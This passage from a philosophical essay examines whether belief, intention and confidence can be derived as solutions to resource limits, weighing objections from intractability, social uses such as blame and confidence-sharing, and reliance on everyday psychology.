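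Psychologists have also tried to get around intractability by saying that people use heuristics to solve the hard problem. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham argue that this does not work. If a quick method always gave the right answer, the problem would not be hard, and if it sometimes gives a different answer, the theory's description of what people are doing is wrong. Another approach is to say only that people behave "as if" they were solving the problem. Van Rooij and Kwisthout examine five interpretations of this phrase and find that none avoids the difficulty. Both works recommend changing the theory so that it attributes to people a problem they could solve.

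Icard replies, as he does to the regress of deciding how to think, that the theorist ranks the designs and the agent doesn't have to. This answers the objection that people can't calculate the best way to think, but it is a weaker answer to the objection about evolution, because ranking designs from outside does not show that any process would produce the best one.

A designer can sometimes find the best program, as Russell and Subramanian did for their mail sorter. For more complicated cases, they propose a looser standard: a program is good enough if, given a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do as well as the best program does on the original machine. But unlike evolution, a designer can choose a task that is easy to analyse.

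Intractability therefore weakens the inevitability claim much more than the plausibility claim. The inevitability claim requires almost any process of optimisation to reach designs that have beliefs. Belief is a plausible solution if creatures with something like beliefs did better than their close relatives without them, and a series of small changes could lead from one to the other. Derivations rarely describe such a series, as Dennett admitted about his own tower of creatures.

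### A research method or a claim about minds

Some critics, including the psychologist Dobromir Rahnev in a 2020 response to Lieder and Griffiths, have asked whether resource rationality is a method or a claim about people. A researcher can generate hypotheses by assuming that people make the best use of their resources, and need not believe that they do. Rahnev thought that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes slid from assuming this to believing it.

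Lieder and Griffiths reply that they assume people are resource-rational only as a way to search through the endless possible mechanisms of the mind. They agree with Rahnev that their method couldn't prove that people are resource-rational, even if they were. The method's successes show only that the assumption is useful, which it can be even for studying people who fall well short of the ideal.

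This is a good defence of the method, but it makes the method less useful for explaining why we have beliefs. Suppose a psychologist assumes that people save effort, predicts that they will ignore distant obstacles in a maze, and finds that they do. The experiment supports the prediction regardless of how the psychologist came up with it. A philosopher who derives belief already knows that people have beliefs, so the derivation adds only the claim that they have them because beliefs save resources. If saving resources is just an assumption that helps with the search, the derivation doesn't explain why people have beliefs.

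Icard hopes for more than a search method, and suggests that a successful analysis may point towards how a capacity arose, provided that it arose through optimisation and not as a by-product. The redness of blood, for example, is a by-product of the haemoglobin that carries oxygen. Someone could invent a problem that red blood solves, such as making wounds easy to notice, but this would not explain why blood is red, even if the solution were a good one. Outright belief could likewise save effort and still be a by-product of language. Icard acknowledges that tracing how a mental capacity evolved is usually infeasible, which makes such hypotheses hard to refute.

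The general claim that people use their resources well is also hard to refute. Lieder and Griffiths point out that the mechanism that works best on average can still make bad decisions in particular cases, so a few examples of poor thinking are weak evidence against the claim. When critics cited failures of human memory, Lieder and Griffiths replied that memory may be better suited to problems our ancestors faced, such as finding their way, than to memorising ten-digit numbers. That may be true, but testing it would require independent evidence about those problems.

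Published successes may also give too favourable an impression. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* argues from case studies that the choice of tasks and the choice of models both undermine claims that human thinking is close to optimal. Lieder and Griffiths have seen no evidence that researchers leave failed analyses unpublished, but find it plausible that this would happen with any new method. The risk is at least as great in philosophy, because an author who can't think of a problem that a mental state solves has little to write about.

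### Problems that involve other people

A mental capacity might also solve a different problem from the one in the derivation. Most of the arguments so far concern an agent on its own, but people use their beliefs, intentions and confidence when dealing with one another.

The philosopher Lara Buchak argued in 2014 that belief has a role in holding people responsible that credences can't fill. Suppose a phone disappears from a room containing only a man and a woman, and all you know is that men steal phones ten times as often as women. Your credence that the man took it should be 10/11, or about 91%, but it would be wrong to blame him. If you had no such statistics, but a witness who is right 91% of the time said she saw him take it, your credence would be the same, but blaming him would be much more reasonable. Blame therefore seems to depend on whether you believe he did it, and not just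 on how probable it is.

This is a difficulty for the view that outright belief exists to save effort, since ruling out the woman would save the same effort in both cases. A defender could reply that a belief based only on statistics would not last, because almost any evidence about these two people could overturn it, and reopening the question would take effort. This might explain why people hesitate to form the belief, but not why acting on it would be unfair to the man.

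On John MacFarlane's 2023 account, to believe something is roughly to treat it as a candidate reason, for instance in an argument with someone else. Someone who tells a friend to take the long way round because the bridge is shut is offering a belief as a reason.

Icard suggests that these accounts may also turn out to involve limited resources, because communication uses them too. He describes a way to include two agents in one formula:

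V(σ, λ) = U(σ, λ) − (1/β) · I(S; M)

Here σ is the speaker's way of choosing messages and λ is the listener's way of interpreting them. U measures how well the speaker and listener do together, after subtracting the effort of each message. I(S; M) is the amount of information the messages carry about the world.

Suppose a scout reports whether a bridge is safe. If she used eleven levels of confidence equally often, each report would carry about 3.5 bits, whereas "safe" or "unsafe" carries at most one. If everyone who hears her faces the same stakes, one bit is all they need, and she may as well just say "safe" or "unsafe". If some of them are on foot and others are driving lorries, it may be worth telling them how sure she is. So the same formula can favour sharing outright beliefs in one group and degrees of confidence in another.

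Bratman thinks plans help people coordinate as well as save thought. These two benefits can justify different degrees of commitment. Suppose a hiker could gain 3 units by changing her plans, and reconsidering them would use up 1. On her own, she should reconsider. But if a friend would lose 5 units waiting for her at the original meeting place, they do better together if she keeps to the plan. An experimenter could test which benefit matters more by comparing people who play a game alone with people whose partners depend on them. If both groups kept to their plans equally firmly, that would favour the view that plans mainly save thought, though the people playing alone might be following a habit they learnt with others.

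### Sharing confidence

Nicholas Shea and colleagues suggested in 2014 that metacognition serves partly to let people share how confident they are, which helps them coordinate. A 2010 experiment by Bahador Bahrami and colleagues shows how this can work. Two people watched the same pair of brief displays and each judged which contained a slightly brighter target. When they disagreed, they discussed it and made a joint decision.

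The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, which is higher for someone who can detect smaller differences. They compared the pairs with a model in which the two people accurately tell each other how confident they are and go with whoever is more confident. If their sensitivities are s₁ and s₂, the model predicts that the pair's sensitivity will be

(s₁ + s₂) / √2

The table compares this with √(s₁² + s₂²), the best the pair could do if they also took into account how reliable each person is.

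| Better member | Worse member | Pair that shares confidence | Best possible pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 1.02 |

According to the model, sharing confidence helps only if the worse member is at least about 41% as sensitive as the better one; otherwise the better member would do better alone. The results fitted this pattern. Pairs with similar sensitivities outperformed their better member as long as they could talk freely, even without being told whether their answers were right, while pairs with very different sensitivities did worse than their better member.

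The experiment shows that a sense of confidence is useful to people who can talk about it, but not that it evolved for this purpose. Each person must have had some sense of confidence before there was anything to share. Rats seem to have one too. In a 2014 study by Armin Lak and colleagues, rats waited longer for a delayed reward when they were more likely to have chosen correctly. Rats don't discuss their choices, so the individual account seems to explain this simpler ability better.

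Cecilia Heyes and colleagues argued in 2020 that people acquire much of their explicit metacognition from their culture, by learning from others how to interpret and report feelings about their own thinking. The philosopher Philip Pettit goes further in *When Minds Converse* (2025), arguing that capacities which seem to belong to individual minds, such as making judgements, grow out of talking with others. If either view is right, a derivation that considers only a solitary agent may explain what people share with rats and jays but miss much of what is distinctively human.

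A capacity that people learn from their culture can still save resources, because people can pass on ways of thinking that save effort, as they pass on methods for solving a Rubik's cube. But a cultural origin is a reason to doubt that a creature living alone would inevitably develop the capacity.

Social and individual explanations can also support each other. Suppose a person uses 3 units of resources to keep track of how confident she is. Doing so helps her decide when to check her own answers, which gains her 2 units, and she gains 2 more by telling others how confident she is. Neither benefit alone would make up for the resources used, but the two together would. A theorist who considered only the solitary agent would wrongly conclude that keeping track of confidence is wasteful. The explanations conflict when they predict different things, as they do about the stolen phone.

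Doyle points out that some limits on an agent's reasoning would remain even with unlimited resources. Some come from building a complicated agent out of simpler parts, and others from treating its states as sets of beliefs, preferences and intentions. Separate beliefs and intentions might therefore exist partly because a mind made of separate parts is easier to build or modify. That reason is neither social nor a matter of using less energy or memory once the mind is running.

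### Starting from everyday psychology

Everyone who has derived belief, desire and intention knew those words beforehand. Icard says if creature construction succeeds, everyday concepts will have been an "essential guide" to what produces intelligent behaviour. Grice checked each imagined creature against the mental concepts we apply to similar animals. Doyle assumes that an agent's states consist of beliefs, desires and intentions, in line with standard practice in artificial intelligence. A theorist who starts with a list of mental states and looks for a problem that each one solves may find a problem for every item, even if the list describes the mind incorrectly.

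One test for this is to start with the resource problem and see whether its solutions have everyday names. Often they don't. No one would mention Q-values or the successor representation when explaining why a friend took the bus, though there is some evidence that people use something like both. If theorists had started with these solutions, they might have drawn up a different list of basic mental states.

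Icard partly answers this objection by treating everyday concepts as only a starting point. He thinks they are ambiguous and leave open most of the features that determine how many resources a mind needs. He therefore asks what inner structures would have to be like to play the roles we associate with belief or intention, and the answer may support the everyday concept or change it. If a derivation fails, the theorist should revise the list.

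This has already happened to some extent. Icard's suggestion about sampling would remove outright belief from the list as a separate state. The evidence that people's values affect their judgements of probability makes belief and desire look less separate than everyday psychology suggests. Icard also thinks that resource limits may help explain mind-wandering, trust and emotion, which are not on the traditional list of belief, desire and intention.

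However, a theorist whose derivation fails can also keep the mental state and look for another problem that it solves. If outright belief does not save effort, perhaps it helps people to assign blame, or if not that, to give reasons. Each suggestion may be good, but a theorist who is always willing to try another will never have to revise the list of mental states. To avoid this, theorists would have to say in advance what result would count as a failure. For example, the argument for keeping beliefs and desires apart predicts that an animal with many changing goals will store what it knows separately from what it wants. If researchers found that such animals did just as well, with no more memory, by learning a separate response for every goal, the argument would have failed for those animals, even if it is natural to say they have beliefs.
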